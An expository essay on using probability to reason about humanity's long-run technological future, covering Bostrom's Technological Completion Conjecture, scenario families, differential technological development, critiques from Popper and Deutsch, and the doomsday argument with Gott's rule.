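# Using probability to reason about the long-run future of technology without predicting it

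## What it means to reason about the future without predicting it

Probabilistic reasoning about the long-run future uses degrees of belief, odds and rates to study what may become of humanity and its technology, mostly without naming inventions or years. Its main writers are the philosophers Nick Bostrom, John Leslie and Toby Ord, the astrophysicist Richard Gott, the economist Robin Hanson and the researcher Anders Sandberg. It differs from technology forecasting, which extends a trend to a date, and from the scenario planning of many professional futurists, who describe several plausible futures and prepare for all of them, often without estimating how likely each one is.

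Bostrom, who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, is the central figure. *The Doomsday Invention*, a *New Yorker* profile (Khatchadourian, 2015), describes him as a thinker who "rarely makes concrete predictions" and who relies on probability theory to find insights where none seem possible. Bostrom told Khatchadourian that he had little taste for science fiction, because anyone can think of something radical. He was interested in "whether we can discover some sufficient reason for updating our credence function". A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1, and a person's credence function is the full set of their credences.

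Bostrom first called this kind of reasoning prediction. *Predictions from Philosophy?* (Bostrom, 1997) proposed "a philosophy whose aim is prediction". He imagined a polymath who knows enough of many sciences to work on questions that specialists leave to politicians and the popular press. Philosophers could fill the role, he thought, partly because they are trained to clarify concepts and partly because some old philosophical problems turn out to have empirical consequences. One of his examples is the problem of personal identity, which includes whether a person survives if a machine scans their brain, destroys it, and runs a simulation of it on a computer. If careful thinkers can reach an answer, advanced societies may tend to reach it, and whether their members choose to live as software will depend on what it is.

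The same paper contains the remark that best explains the later work: "Not all interesting statements about the future need to be specific." Bostrom's example is a convergence thesis, the claim that civilisations tend towards the same end state whatever their starting point. Someone could argue for that without any idea what the end state is. Bostrom called his first version of the thesis unsatisfactory and began to make it more precise by asking which civilisations count as possible, how long the "long term" is, and how similar the fates have to be. He also pointed out that sceptics would have to argue for their claim that nobody can know anything about such matters, since it is itself a philosophical thesis.

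### Predictability as a matter of degree

Twelve years later, *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) gave a fuller defence, arguing that "predictability is a matter of degree". Picking out the one scenario that will happen requires the most foresight, and hardly anyone can do it. But someone who can rule out only one scenario still knows something about the future, as does someone who can rule out none but has some basis for giving them different probabilities. If there are grounds for criticising one probability distribution as less reasonable than another, Bostrom counts that as a degree of predictability too.

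We can show that someone's beliefs about the future are inconsistent without having any view on how long civilisation will last. Suppose someone is 90% sure that technological civilisation will last another million years, but also thinks that every century carries a 1% chance of destroying it. A million years is ten thousand centuries, and the chance of surviving all of them at that rate is 0.99^10,000, which is less than one in a trillion trillion trillion. To be consistent, this person has to give up the 90%, decide that a typical century is far safer, or explain why the danger will largely disappear after some early period.

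Bostrom was partly arguing against a position he found in the literature on nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. In *Nanotechnology and Societal Transformation*, a paper for a government workshop in September 2000, Crow and Sarewitz asked why science policy pays so little attention to the social effects of research. They thought one reason was the belief that we cannot prepare for the future of science and technology because we cannot predict it. They called that belief irrelevant. Preparation, they wrote, "obviously does not require accurate prediction"; it requires a foundation of knowledge, a capacity to learn from experience, close attention to the present, and institutions healthy enough to adapt in time. They wanted historical study of how societies had absorbed earlier technologies, continuous monitoring of nanotechnology research, and a process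 through which researchers, officials and the public could steer that research.

Bostrom replied that each item on their list relied on a prediction. Learning from experience helps only if the lessons of the past will apply to future situations. Attention to the present helps only if the present contains stable trends or other clues to what comes next. And somebody has to work out which institutions will prove resilient. He concluded that every meaningful decision involves prediction in the strict sense. For example, you lift a glass to your mouth because you predict that drinking will quench your thirst.

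I think the reply is correct, though it refutes a somewhat broader claim than the one Crow and Sarewitz made. Bostrom attributes to them the view that predictability is irrelevant. They were rejecting the inference from "we cannot predict" to "we cannot prepare", and the word "accurate" matters in their sentence. They did call predicting the future of nanotechnology an impossible task, but a few lines later they reasoned about it conditionally. If tiny sensors can produce detailed health profiles of individuals, they argued, insurers will want to use them, and that could undermine a system that spreads risk because nobody knows who will fall ill. That is a prediction of the form "if x, then y", one of the forms Bostrom wants to improve.

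Guston and Sarewitz (2002), in *Real-time technology assessment*, granted that every decision rests on some expectation about the future, but pointed out that a society can do a lot with limited foresight. Nobody can predict an individual hurricane far in advance, yet building codes, land-use planning and emergency plans greatly reduce the harm. In general, they advised taking small, informed steps and seeing what happens, as a central bank does when it changes interest rates slightly and watches the economy.

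The hurricane example supports both sides. People writing a building code don't need to know the date of the next storm, but they do need some idea of how often storms strike that coast and how strong they get. An estimated rate of this kind is knowledge about the future. The two sides still disagree about how much can be achieved by taking small steps and correcting mistakes. Trial and error works only if people survive their mistakes and get feedback in time, and Guston and Sarewitz themselves say that its success depends on good monitoring of the system. Bostrom worries about cases where those conditions fail, because there may be traps that we could avoid only through foresight.

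None of this shows that we can have the foresight we need, and Bostrom concedes that needing a realistic picture of the future does not mean we can have one. The glass of water example is weak support, because our expectations about drinking water rest on having done it thousands of times. The case for foresight has to be made one argument at a time, which requires some vocabulary.

### The working vocabulary

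The conditional probability of A given B, written P(A | B), is the probability that A is true supposing B is true. It equals the probability that both are true divided by the probability of B. P(A | B) and P(B | A) can be very different. For example, nearly everyone in a hospital bed is ill, but only a small share of ill people are in one.

Bayes' theorem turns one order into the other. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

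P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

Write this down for two rival hypotheses, divide one line by the other, and the awkward term P(E) drops out. What is left is the odds form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The prior odds are the odds between the two hypotheses before the evidence comes in, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other.

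Suppose you wonder whether a neighbour has gone on holiday. Before looking, you put the chance at 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9. Then you see that her car is not in the drive. If she were away, the car would be missing nine times in ten, say. If she were not, it would still be missing three times in ten, because she sometimes drives to work. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.3 = 3, so the odds move from 1 to 9 to 3 to 9, a probability of 25%. Next you notice letters jammed in her letterbox, a sight you would expect 80% of the time if she were away and 4% of the time if she were at home. That ratio is 20. The odds become 60 to 9, and the probability about 87%. (Multiplying the two ratios is legitimate only if the clues are independent of each other once we settle whether she is away.)

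Now suppose the top letter is a postcard from Lisbon with a tram on it. Finding this is very improbable, but it should not change your estimate of whether she is away, because it is just as improbable if she is at home. Bostrom makes this point against a common misunderstanding of such arguments. Evidence should change your estimate only if it is more probable on one hypothesis than on the other, however improbable it is overall.

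Expected value also accounts for what is at stake. It is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability, so a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing £1,000 has an expected value of minus £10.

A hazard rate is the probability that an event happens in a given period if it has not already happened. Small rates add up over time. At a constant 0.1% a year, the event has about a 10% chance of happening within a century and about a 63% chance within a thousand years. Bostrom observes that the cumulative probability of human extinction can only increase with time, but the annual risk might drop sharply once humanity has survived certain dangerous inventions or settled other planets.

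Extinction is the clearest example of an existential risk, a concept that Khatchadourian traces to an article Bostrom published in 2002. The term also covers any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, even if the species survives. Bostrom gives the example of a global tyranny that is horrible enough to count and impossible to overthrow. But if *Homo sapiens* disappeared after creating new forms of intelligent life that carried on what we valued, that might not be an existential disaster.

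The remaining term is the observation selection effect, a bias that arises because some facts can be observed only if observers exist. If you asked the passengers on a moving train whether they had caught it, you would conclude that nobody misses trains. Khatchadourian reports Bostrom's argument that we cannot learn the odds of extinction from history, because nobody can go through extinction twice. Any species that looks for its own extinction in the record will fail to find it, however dangerous its past was.

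### What such arguments deliver in place of a date

Forecasters usually make statements of the form "X by year Y with probability p". Bostrom has made a few. In the 1997 paper, for example, he said that superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the best humans in practically every field, had a better than even chance of arriving within 40 years. The great merit of such forecasts is that they can eventually be checked. Given enough of them from one person, we can see whether the things they called 70% likely happened about 70% of the time. On his current home page, by contrast, Bostrom writes that the birth of superintelligence is "presumably not very far off", and with no year attached, it is hard to say what would count against this. But a dated forecast requires knowledge of timing, which is usually the weakest part of what anyone knows about technologies that nobody has yet built.

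The arguments that Bostrom and the others are known for mostly yield something else.

We can reason about the future without predicting it by showing that certain claims cannot all be true, while leaving open which of them is false. Bostrom gives an early example with four assumptions: primitive life has a significant chance of leading to a technological civilisation; such civilisations, if they prosper, soon learn to build self-replicating space probes; they then have a significant chance of colonising space with them; and we would notice if they had come our way. If we discovered that life had arisen independently on Mars, that would suggest it arises on a vast number of planets. Under the four assumptions, we should then have noticed another civilisation, and we have not. Bostrom concludes that at least one of the assumptions would then be false, with a probability above 99%.

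If a person is 99% certain that at least one of four claims is false, their credences in the four can add up to no more than 3.01. Someone who is 90% confident of each has a total of 3.6 and must revise at least one of these credences. The simulation argument, which concerns the possibility that we live inside a computer simulation, is a clear example of this structure because it concludes that at least one of three propositions is true. Another constraint comes from Bostrom's Technological Completion Conjecture, the claim that if development does not effectively cease, humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Someone who accepts the conjecture and expects development to continue cannot also hold that such a capability is technologically possible but will never arrive.

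Some arguments provide only a likelihood ratio, which tells people how much to change their odds but not what odds to start from. If evidence favours a hypothesis by a factor of ten, someone who began at 1% should move to about 9%, and someone who began at 50% should move to about 91%, so they still disagree after making the same update. The doomsday argument works this way. It treats a person's place in the order of human births as evidence about how many humans there will ever be, and multiplies the odds that person already gave to humanity ending early. Reporting its result as "the probability of doom" is therefore a mistake, because that probability also depends on the person's prior. Reasoning about why the universe appears empty can work the same way, since a fossil on Mars would shift the odds between explanations.

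Suppose a lift has run for 100 days without breaking down. If its chance of breaking down each day were 3% or more, the chance of a run that long would be under 5%. So either the true rate is below 3% or the lift has been fairly lucky. The owner can't tell from this which part will fail or when, but does learn roughly how high the daily risk could be. Arguments from humanity's past survival aim to put a similar bound on the risk of natural catastrophe. They face an added difficulty, because nobody would be around to record human extinction, whereas somebody would have recorded a breakdown of the lift. Models that treat inventions as draws from an urn apply the same calculation to the future. If each of 100 new technologies carried a 1% chance of ruin, the chance of getting past all of them would be about 37%. Anyone who thinks the odds are better than that must think the risk per invention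 is lower.

A **break-even threshold** is the value of an unknown probability at which two choices are equally good. If a precaution costs 2 units and would remove the risk of losing 1,000, it is worth taking once the probability of the loss exceeds 2/1,000, or 0.2%. If it would only halve the risk, the threshold is 0.4%. Two people who put the probability at 1% and 30% disagree seriously about the danger, but they can still agree to take the precaution. Bostrom's expected-value arguments about existential risk rely on this kind of threshold, which is the closest the approach comes to practical advice. However, the result can depend mostly on a single assumption. By Khatchadourian's account, Bostrom regards the consequences of extinction as close to infinitely bad, and a loss that large puts the threshold so near zero that almost any probability exceeds it. The argument then depends much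 less on how likely the disaster is than on whether one accepts the value placed on avoiding it.

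## Why the distant future may be easier to judge than the near one

A forecast can be more reliable when it reaches further ahead, although we usually expect the opposite. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom gives the example of a traveller whose location may be very hard to predict an hour after she sets out, even though we can predict that she will have reached her destination after five hours. He suggests that humanity's very long-term future may also be relatively easy to predict, because natural sciences such as cosmology can study it.

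The analogy works because the traveller has a destination and we know roughly how long the journey takes. Humanity has no itinerary, so Bostrom needs another reason to think that many different courses of history lead to the same outcome. He offers a conjecture about the capabilities that technology will eventually provide, and an argument that civilisation is unlikely to stay for long within the narrow range of conditions humans have known so far.

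### The Technological Completion Conjecture

Bostrom's conjecture is that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", then "all important basic capabilities ...". He uses "technology" broadly, for all the useful information that people pass on through culture, so language and double-entry bookkeeping count as well as tractors. In his sense, a technology is possible if it is consistent with physical laws and material constraints, even if nobody yet knows how to build it.

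The conjecture is about capabilities, and several routes may lead to the same one. If funders neglect one line of research, another may produce the capability. Or better instruments and deeper understanding may eventually make the neglected route so easy that a tiny effort is enough. Bostrom compares research effort to sand poured into a large box. Where the sand is poured determines where piles build up first, but if the pouring continues, the whole box fills.

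He points out that this could be false in two ways, so it is not a tautology. Some capability might depend on a technology that is physically possible but so difficult that no amount of effort would produce it. Or people might never develop the only technology that gives some important capability, even though they could and research on everything else continues.

A bigger weakness is that Bostrom does not say exactly what makes a capability "important" or "basic", or how little research would count as having effectively ceased. A defender could dismiss any missing capability as unimportant. The conjecture also has no deadline, so no amount of waiting could refute it. Bostrom allows that someone might find the underlying idea plausible without believing the conjecture strictly true, and could then look for exceptions. It is probably best to treat the conjecture as a default expectation.

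Even if the conjecture is true, we would learn little from it unless we could work out which technologies are possible. For this Bostrom relies on what the engineer Eric Drexler, best known for his work on nanotechnology, called theoretical applied science or exploratory engineering. It uses established physical laws and computer simulation to study systems that nobody can build yet. Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009) presents it as a way to find lower bounds on what future technology could do. In the early twentieth century, for example, engineers lacked the metalworking and expertise to build large rockets, but they understood the physics of rocket propulsion. The Russian pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky could therefore show that rockets could leave the Earth. Robin Hanson, in Overcoming Bias' *My Critique Of Drexler*, quotes Drexler's description of the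 subject as the "timeless implications of known physical law", which Drexler contrasts with the time-bound consequences of human actions.

A sound design shows that a technology is possible, but failing to find one does not show that it is impossible. Experts can also disagree about whether a design is sound. Bostrom concedes that considerable work of this kind on molecular nanotechnology had not produced a consensus that it is feasible. The physicist Richard Jones agrees in Soft Machines' *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems* that machines can operate at the level of single molecules, because living cells contain many examples. Those examples are firmer evidence than a calculation, but they do not settle whether Drexler's own designs would work.

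Suppose someone is 90% confident in the conjecture, 80% confident that development will never effectively cease, and 70% confident that a certain important capability is technologically possible. The chances that these beliefs are false add up to 60% (10%, 20% and 30%), so the chance that all three are true is at least 40%. To be consistent, this person must give the capability at least a 40% chance of arriving eventually, though they can still have no opinion about when. Bostrom asks sceptics whether they think a technology will never exist, even in 10,000 years, or only that it will take longer than enthusiasts expect.

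### Four families of scenarios

Bostrom sorts humanity's possible futures into extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity. He defines extinction as humanity dying out without any meaningful successor, and he suggests a period of 100,000 years to make the question specific.

In a recurrent collapse, global civilisation falls and rebuilds repeatedly. Every collapse so far has been local, and other advanced societies have survived. An endless global cycle would need an unusual cause that brings down every advanced civilisation, whatever it does to prevent collapse, but never kills everyone.

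A plateau means that development levels off, either near today's level or somewhat above it. Bostrom finds a permanent halt at today's level implausible, because it would mean we had reached the final human condition during a period of exceptionally rapid change. If the economy kept growing as fast as it did in the half century before he wrote, the world would be almost fifty times richer by 2100. A higher plateau would also need an explanation, and he considers several. The laws of physics seem to permit much more advanced societies. If people could divide the work into feasible steps, technical difficulty would only delay development. To stop it altogether, a barrier would have to resist step-by-step progress and block biotechnology, nanotechnology, artificial intelligence and every other route. Humanity might also decide to stop, but the decision would have to bind every country for tens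 of thousands of years, and the surveillance or mind control needed to enforce it might itself transform the human condition.

Bostrom calls that kind of transformation posthumanity. A society counts as posthuman if, for example, it has more than a trillion people or a life expectancy above 500 years, or if it has changed as much in some other way. It need not have altered human biology. Bostrom avoids the word "progress" because a posthuman society might not be a good place to live.

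He then considers how the probabilities change over longer periods. The chance that humanity has gone extinct and the chance that it has at some point become posthuman can both only rise. Recurrent collapse becomes less likely, because each cycle brings another chance of dying out or developing into something new. A plateau also becomes less likely, but it may last longer than a pattern of repeated collapse, because a very stable political system could prevent change.

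### Absorbing states

An absorbing state is a condition that, once entered, is never left, such as extinction. Suppose for the moment that posthumanity is another, and that every century humanity has a 5% chance of going extinct and a 10% chance of becoming posthuman. These rates are invented for illustration. The chance of remaining in the present condition is then 85% for one century and 0.85^n for n centuries, or about 20% for ten centuries and about 0.03% for fifty.

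We can also work out where humanity ends up. To go extinct in a particular century, it must first remain in the present condition through all the earlier ones. Adding up the chances for every century gives

0.05 + 0.85 × 0.05 + 0.85² × 0.05 + … = 0.05 / 0.15 = 1/3.

The same sum for posthumanity gives 2/3, so the eventual odds of extinction against posthumanity are 1 to 2, the ratio of the rates we assumed.

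The example supports the traveller analogy only when we ask whether humanity will still be in its present condition. We can be 85% confident that it will be after one century, and almost certain that it will not be after fifty. The question is hardest to judge at around four centuries, when the chance is about 52%. If we ask instead which condition humanity will be in, the distant future is harder to judge than the next century, because our best guess, posthumanity, has only a two-thirds chance of being right.

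The timing and the eventual odds both depend on the rates. If the chances were 1% for extinction and 14% for posthumanity, humanity would leave its present condition just as quickly, but the eventual odds would be 1 to 14. If they were 0.5% and 1%, the eventual odds would still be 1 to 2, but humanity would have a 47% chance of remaining in its present condition after fifty centuries.

Even the claim that humanity must eventually leave depends on an assumption. In discussing recurrent collapse, Bostrom himself says that the pattern is certain to end unless the chance of a breakout falls towards zero fast enough. We can make "fast enough" precise by adding up, over all future centuries, the chance that humanity leaves in that century if it has not already left. If the total grows without limit, humanity is certain to leave eventually, but if the total is finite and no single chance is 100%,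 humanity might remain for ever.

| Chance of leaving the present condition | Still in it after 10 centuries | After 50 centuries | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% every century | 20% | 0.03% | 0% |
| 1.5% every century | 86% | 47% | 0% |
| 15% in the first century, halving each century | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| 15% in the first century, 15%/2 in the second, 15%/3 in the third, and so on | 63% | 50% | 0% |

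When the chance halves each century, the total approaches 30%, so about 73% of histories never leave the present condition. In the last row the total grows without limit, so humanity is certain to leave eventually, but about 23% of histories are still in the present condition after a million years.

These rates may fall. Bostrom suggests that extinction may become less likely after an early period of danger. Transforming breakthroughs might also become less likely if people make the easiest discoveries first. In a shorter article with the same title, Bostrom describes how development could stop. In the past, when one country adopted policies that halted growth, others kept developing until they could invade it or force it to reform. A singleton, a world order with a single decision-maker, would have no outside competitor, and new surveillance technology might protect it from revolt.

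Posthumanity may not be an absorbing state either, since Bostrom allows that a posthuman civilisation could return to a human condition. If it had some fixed chance of doing so each century, extinction would be certain over an unlimited period, because at our original rates every return brings a one-in-three chance of going extinct before becoming posthuman again. A civilisation that returned five times would have only about a 13% chance of surviving. Bostrom answers that the chance of going back might also decline over time. The calculation therefore supports a direction of change as long as the chance of leaving does not fall too quickly, but it does not give a date or the relative odds of extinction and posthumanity.

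### Changing the order of inventions

If important capabilities will arrive sooner or later, trying to prevent one forever is unlikely to work, but people may still be able to influence which comes first. Bostrom proposed such a policy in *Existential Risks* (2002), before he published the conjecture. He argued that it is probably impossible to prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential, at least in a world of many independent powers and limited surveillance. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but a single breach of a ban on self-replicating machines that destroy the natural environment could be fatal. He therefore recommended **differential technological development**, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect us from other technologies.

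For example, suppose a weapon will become available in 40 years and an effective defence in 60, and that each year in between carries a 1% chance of catastrophe. The total risk over those 20 years is about 18%. If policy delays the weapon by ten years and brings the defence forward by five, the gap shrinks to five years and the risk to about 5%. The policy reduces the risk by changing when the two technologies arrive, without preventing either one.

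Bostrom applied the idea to vaccines and biological weapons, and to superintelligence. In 2002 he thought it would be better to get superintelligence before advanced nanotechnology. He argued that we would have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point, and that superintelligence could help us develop defences against dangerous nanotechnology more quickly. Getting nanotechnology first would do little to reduce the dangers of superintelligence. He made a possible exception if it matters that superintelligence comes from copying human minds into computers, since nanotechnology would make that much easier.

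The policy requires us to know in advance which research is dangerous, and one of Bostrom's own examples shows how difficult that can be. Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for controlling mice accidentally created a form of mousepox that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. The project was meant for pest control, so nobody looking for weapons research to slow down would have chosen it.

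### Whether anyone can foresee future knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper made a general argument against predictions of this sort in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He reasoned that the growth of knowledge strongly influences human history, and that we cannot predict by rational or scientific methods how our knowledge will grow, so we cannot predict the future course of history. The premise about knowledge is plausible because a person who could describe next century's discoveries in full would already have made them.

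Bostrom can accept a lot of this. Popper allowed that laws can rule out certain events even if they cannot determine a single course for the future, and Bostrom counts ruling things out as a degree of predictability. It is also possible to predict that people will gain a capability without knowing everything they will have to learn on the way. Tsiolkovsky could see that rockets would be able to leave the Earth, though he did not know how later engineers would build them.

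Popper's argument is stronger against the conjecture's condition that technological development continues. He distinguished laws from trends, which continue only while the circumstances behind them last, and technological development is a trend. Bostrom's conjecture would not be false if development stopped, because it applies only if development continues. But anyone who uses it to predict what will happen also has to argue that development will continue.

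The Oxford physicist David Deutsch goes further than Popper. According to a passage quoted on the personal website noah's notes, he holds that no good explanation can predict an outcome, "or the probability of an outcome", when new knowledge will significantly affect the course of events. This challenges Bostrom's approach, which relies on probabilities where definite predictions are impossible. The same page points out that people in 1900 assigned no probability to nuclear power or the internet, not even a low one, because they had not thought of them.

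Taken literally, Deutsch's rule seems too strong. Nobody knows what runners and coaches will learn over the next century, but we can be confident that the marathon world record will be no slower in 2100 than it is now, unless the rules change, because a record stands until somebody beats it. Bostrom's claim that the cumulative chance of extinction can only rise is safe for a similar reason.

Any figure for the chance of extinction in the thirtieth century is partly a guess about what people will have discovered by then, including how to prevent extinction. The assumption that the chance of leaving will not fall too quickly is also a guess about future knowledge. We would still not know these chances if Bostrom replied that we have to act anyway and that some estimates are easier to defend than others. Bostrom and Deutsch are closer on the conjecture itself than their disagreement about probability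 suggests. Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people can achieve anything the laws of physics do not forbid, given the right knowledge, though Bostrom's claim is about what they eventually will do.

### Path dependence and the belief in inevitability

A process is path-dependent when early events have lasting effects on where it ends up. For example, once a country has laid thousands of miles of railway track, changing the distance between the rails is very expensive, even if a different width would have been better. But the country can run trains at either width, and Bostrom makes a similar distinction. He accepts that a rerun of history might have had a different Industrial Revolution, or none, and that there may be important points at which technology could go either way. But he denies that short-term choices affect which important basic capabilities people eventually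 get. How people use those capabilities, or whether they use them at all, may still depend on the order in which they arrive and on laws, culture and chance.

This reply fails if an early choice leads to extinction or to a regime that ends research. The conjecture would not be false, because development would have ceased, but it would no longer help us judge what happens. Differential technological development also depends on some path dependence, since changing the order of inventions would have little point if the order had no lasting effects.

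In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) bring a related criticism to the debate about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses humans across a range of tasks. They argue that "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, and sceptics disagree mainly about history and philosophy, not technical facts. The two sides differ over whether intelligence must be biological, how far ahead it makes sense to predict, and whether innovation will speed up, hold steady or stagnate. Fisher and Severini trace the confident version of transformationalism partly to the writer Vernor Vinge. In 1983 he made a claim with the same structure as the traveller analogy, that we could be more certain that a technological singularity would come than of how it would come about.

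Fisher and Severini call Bostrom a "weak" transformationalist because he treats the transformation as likely but not guaranteed. They read him as saying that posthumanity requires present trends to continue indefinitely and superintelligence to be feasible, but both conditions are stricter than those in his paper. His conjecture requires only that development does not effectively cease, so it could be true even if growth were slow. Longer lives or a much larger population could also make a society posthuman without superintelligence.

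Their point about stagnation is harder to answer. They cite economic research suggesting that research productivity may be halving about every 13 years. If that continued, keeping growth at its old rate for a thousand years would take about 77 doublings of research effort, a more than 10^23-fold increase. Growth would have to slow long before then. Bostrom can reply that slow progress would still reach the same point eventually. But if each major step took twice as long as the one before, starting with one century, twenty steps would take about 100 million years, and humanity would have to survive all of them. So even if every step is feasible, humanity may not complete them all.

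But predicting a plateau is no safer than predicting endless growth. Fisher and Severini describe how Theodore Modis, a prominent critic of singularity forecasts, fitted a levelling-off curve to internet adoption in 2005 and expected use to settle at around 72%. Use in the United States later reached about 92%.

They also warn that belief in inevitability can be self-fulfilling. If governments and companies believe that AGI is coming whatever they do, each has a reason to try to build it first, and their efforts make it more likely. Bostrom could reply that his conjecture is conditional and that differential development assumes people have choices. But his 2002 argument for getting superintelligence early relied on the assumption that we would have to face its dangers "no matter what". Developers could use the same reasoning to justify going faster, and if enough of them did, the chance of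 stopping or delaying the technology would fall.

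## Inferring humanity's lifespan from one's place in it: the doomsday argument

The last section's examples used made-up chances of extinction. The doomsday argument is an attempt to learn something about the real chances from a fact we already know, roughly how many people were born before us. The astrophysicist Brandon Carter thought of it first but did not publish it. John Leslie published it in 1989 and became its main defender, and Richard Gott published his own version in 1993.

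### From the urn to the human race

Bostrom (1997) introduces the argument with two urns. One holds ten balls and the other a million, numbered from 1 in each urn, but you don't know which urn is which. You draw a ball at random from the left urn and it is number 7. The chance of drawing that ball is one in ten if the left urn is the small one and one in a million if it is the large one, so the draw is 100,000 times as likely if the urn is small. If the two possibilities were equally likely before the draw, the probability that the left urn holds ten balls is now 0.99999.

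Carter and Leslie replace the urns with two possible human races, and the balls with people numbered in order of birth. Bostrom (2002), in *Anthropic Bias*, his book on observation selection effects, works through a case in which the total number of humans who ever live will be either 200 billion or 200 trillion. Suppose the ordinary evidence about wars, germs and asteroids leads you to give the smaller total a probability of 5% and the larger one 95%. You then take into account that your own birth rank is somewhere near 100 billion. (Bostrom uses 60 billion, but any rank below 200 billion gives the same answer.) If you treat yourself as a random draw from all the humans who will ever live, then

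P(your rank | 200 billion) = 1 / 200 billion

P(your rank | 200 trillion) = 1 / 200 trillion.

The likelihood ratio is 1,000, so the odds on the smaller total rise from 5/95 to 5,000/95. The probability that humanity does not have a very long future therefore rises from 5% to about 98%. If the smaller total is right, the remaining 100 billion people would all be born in less than eight centuries at today's rate of about 130 million births a year.

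The result still depends on the prior. Someone who began by giving the smaller total one chance in a million would end at about one in a thousand, which is still low. Leslie put the risk of extinction within five centuries at about 30%, but he thought we could improve our prospects, for example by disarming and watching for asteroids. Those efforts would change the probabilities used in the calculation.

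Your exact birth rank is improbable under either total for the number of humans who will ever live, but it is informative because it could have been too high for the smaller total. If you had been person number 50 trillion, you would have known that the smaller total was wrong.

Critics also often point out, correctly, that a Cro-Magnon using the argument would have reached a false conclusion. Bostrom accepts that probabilistic reasoning misleads people in exceptional positions. If everyone who ever lives concludes that the total number of humans will be at most twenty times their own place in the birth order, the first 5% will be wrong and the other 95% right, however large the total is. But the 95% figure is an average over everyone, and each person also knows a good deal about the time they live in.

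### Gott's interval

Gott's version leaves that other knowledge out. If you come across something at a random moment in its life, there is a 95% chance that the moment falls in the middle 95%. At the beginning of that stretch one fortieth of the life is over, so the future is 39 times as long as the past. At the end of it one fortieth is left, and the future is 1/39 as long. With 95% confidence, then,

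past / 39 < future < 39 × past.

More generally, the chance that something's future will be at least Y times as long as its past is 1/(1 + Y). By this formula, everything has a 50% chance of reaching twice its present age.

In 1969 Gott visited the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. The 50% version of his rule predicts that something will last for between a third of its current age and three times that age, which gave the wall from two years and eight months to 24 more years. It came down 20 years later. *Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves 2008) lists many other things to which Gott applied the rule, including Stonehenge, the journal *Nature*, Microsoft and the 44 plays running on and off Broadway on 27 May 1993. For *Homo sapiens*, which is about 200,000 years old, the 95% version gave between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years.

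Since the population has grown so much, counting births makes more sense than counting years. Bostrom calculates that 60 billion past births imply between 1.5 billion and 2.3 trillion future ones. If the population settled at 12 billion and people lived to 80, there would be 150 million births a year, and the rule would give a 75% chance that humanity ends within 1,200 years.

Predictions with intervals this wide are likely to be correct, so a correct one is only weak evidence for Gott's rule. In 1996, when the Chicago White Sox had not won baseball's World Series since 1917, Gott predicted with 95% confidence that they would win one between 1999 and 5077. They won in 2005. Caves calculated that the rule had given them only a 10% chance of winning by then, whereas assuming that every club was equally likely to win each year gives 26%.

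Caves, a physicist, argues that Gott's rule is true but almost uninformative when you don't know the thing's age, and that it usually fails once you do. If you walk into a cinema at a random moment during a two-hour film, there is an even chance that more than half of the film is still to come. If you then learn that it started 110 minutes ago, you know that ten minutes remain, whereas Gott's rule would give an even chance of at least another 110.

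In most cases we don't know the total length, but we have some idea of how long such things last. Let S(t) be the probability, judged in advance, that something of this kind lasts at least t. Caves shows that the chance of its reaching (1 + Y) times its present age is

S((1 + Y) × age) / S(age).

This equals Gott's 1/(1 + Y) at every age only if S(t) is proportional to 1/t. Anything would then have an even chance of doubling its current age, whether it has lasted ten minutes or ten centuries. Caves concludes that we should use the rule only for things with no identifiable time scale. A good score across all 44 plays would therefore confirm a claim about the whole group, but it wouldn't show that the rule works for a play that opened last night or one that has run for ten years.

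Bostrom makes a similar objection. Someone who plans to blow up Stonehenge tonight should not use its age to estimate how long it will last, and we have plenty of information about humanity's prospects too. Leslie's version avoids this problem because it includes such information in the prior. But Caves and Bostrom both make a second objection that also challenges Leslie's version.

Suppose a town is holding one exhibition this year, which is equally likely to run for 10 days or 100. You visit without knowing the dates, find the exhibition open, and learn that this is its fourth day. You were ten times as likely to find it open if the run was long. But given that it was open, the chance of arriving on day four was 1/10 if the run was short and 1/100 if it was long. These two factors cancel, so the odds stay even. Suppose instead that a friend had promised to take you on a randomly chosen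 day of the run, however long it was. You were then certain to find the exhibition open, so only the chance of arriving on day four matters, and the odds are ten to one in favour of the short run.

Whether the doomsday argument works depends on which of these visits our existence resembles. That is hard to judge, because nobody can arrive before human history begins or after it ends.

### Two rules for reasoning about oneself

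Under the **self-sampling assumption**, you reason as if you were chosen at random from all the actual observers in your reference class, the group to which you compare yourself. This corresponds to going with the friend, because you take for granted that you were going to be one of the observers and ask only which one.

Bostrom supports the assumption by imagining a dungeon of a hundred cells, ninety painted blue on the outside and ten painted red. Each prisoner guesses the colour of their own cell. It seems right to be 90% confident of blue, and if everyone bets on blue, 90% of them win. This works even if the cells weren't assigned at random. Leslie's example spreads the observers over time. Three people in one century each receive an emerald, as do 5,000 people in a later century. If you have an emerald and don't know which century you live in, you should bet on the later one, because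 if everyone does so, 5,000 win and three lose.

But in both examples the number of observers is fixed, while in the doomsday argument we don't know it. Bostrom therefore adds a case in which a machine tosses a fair coin in an otherwise empty world. If it lands tails, the machine creates one man, with a black beard, in a dark room. If it lands heads, it creates two men in separate dark rooms, one with a black beard and one with a white beard. You are one of the men created, and when the lights come on you see that your beard is black. By self-sampling, you were certain to have a black beard if the coin landed tails and had a chance of one half if it landed heads, so the probability of tails rises from 1/2 to 2/3. The doomsday argument has the same structure, with a low birth rank in place of the black beard.

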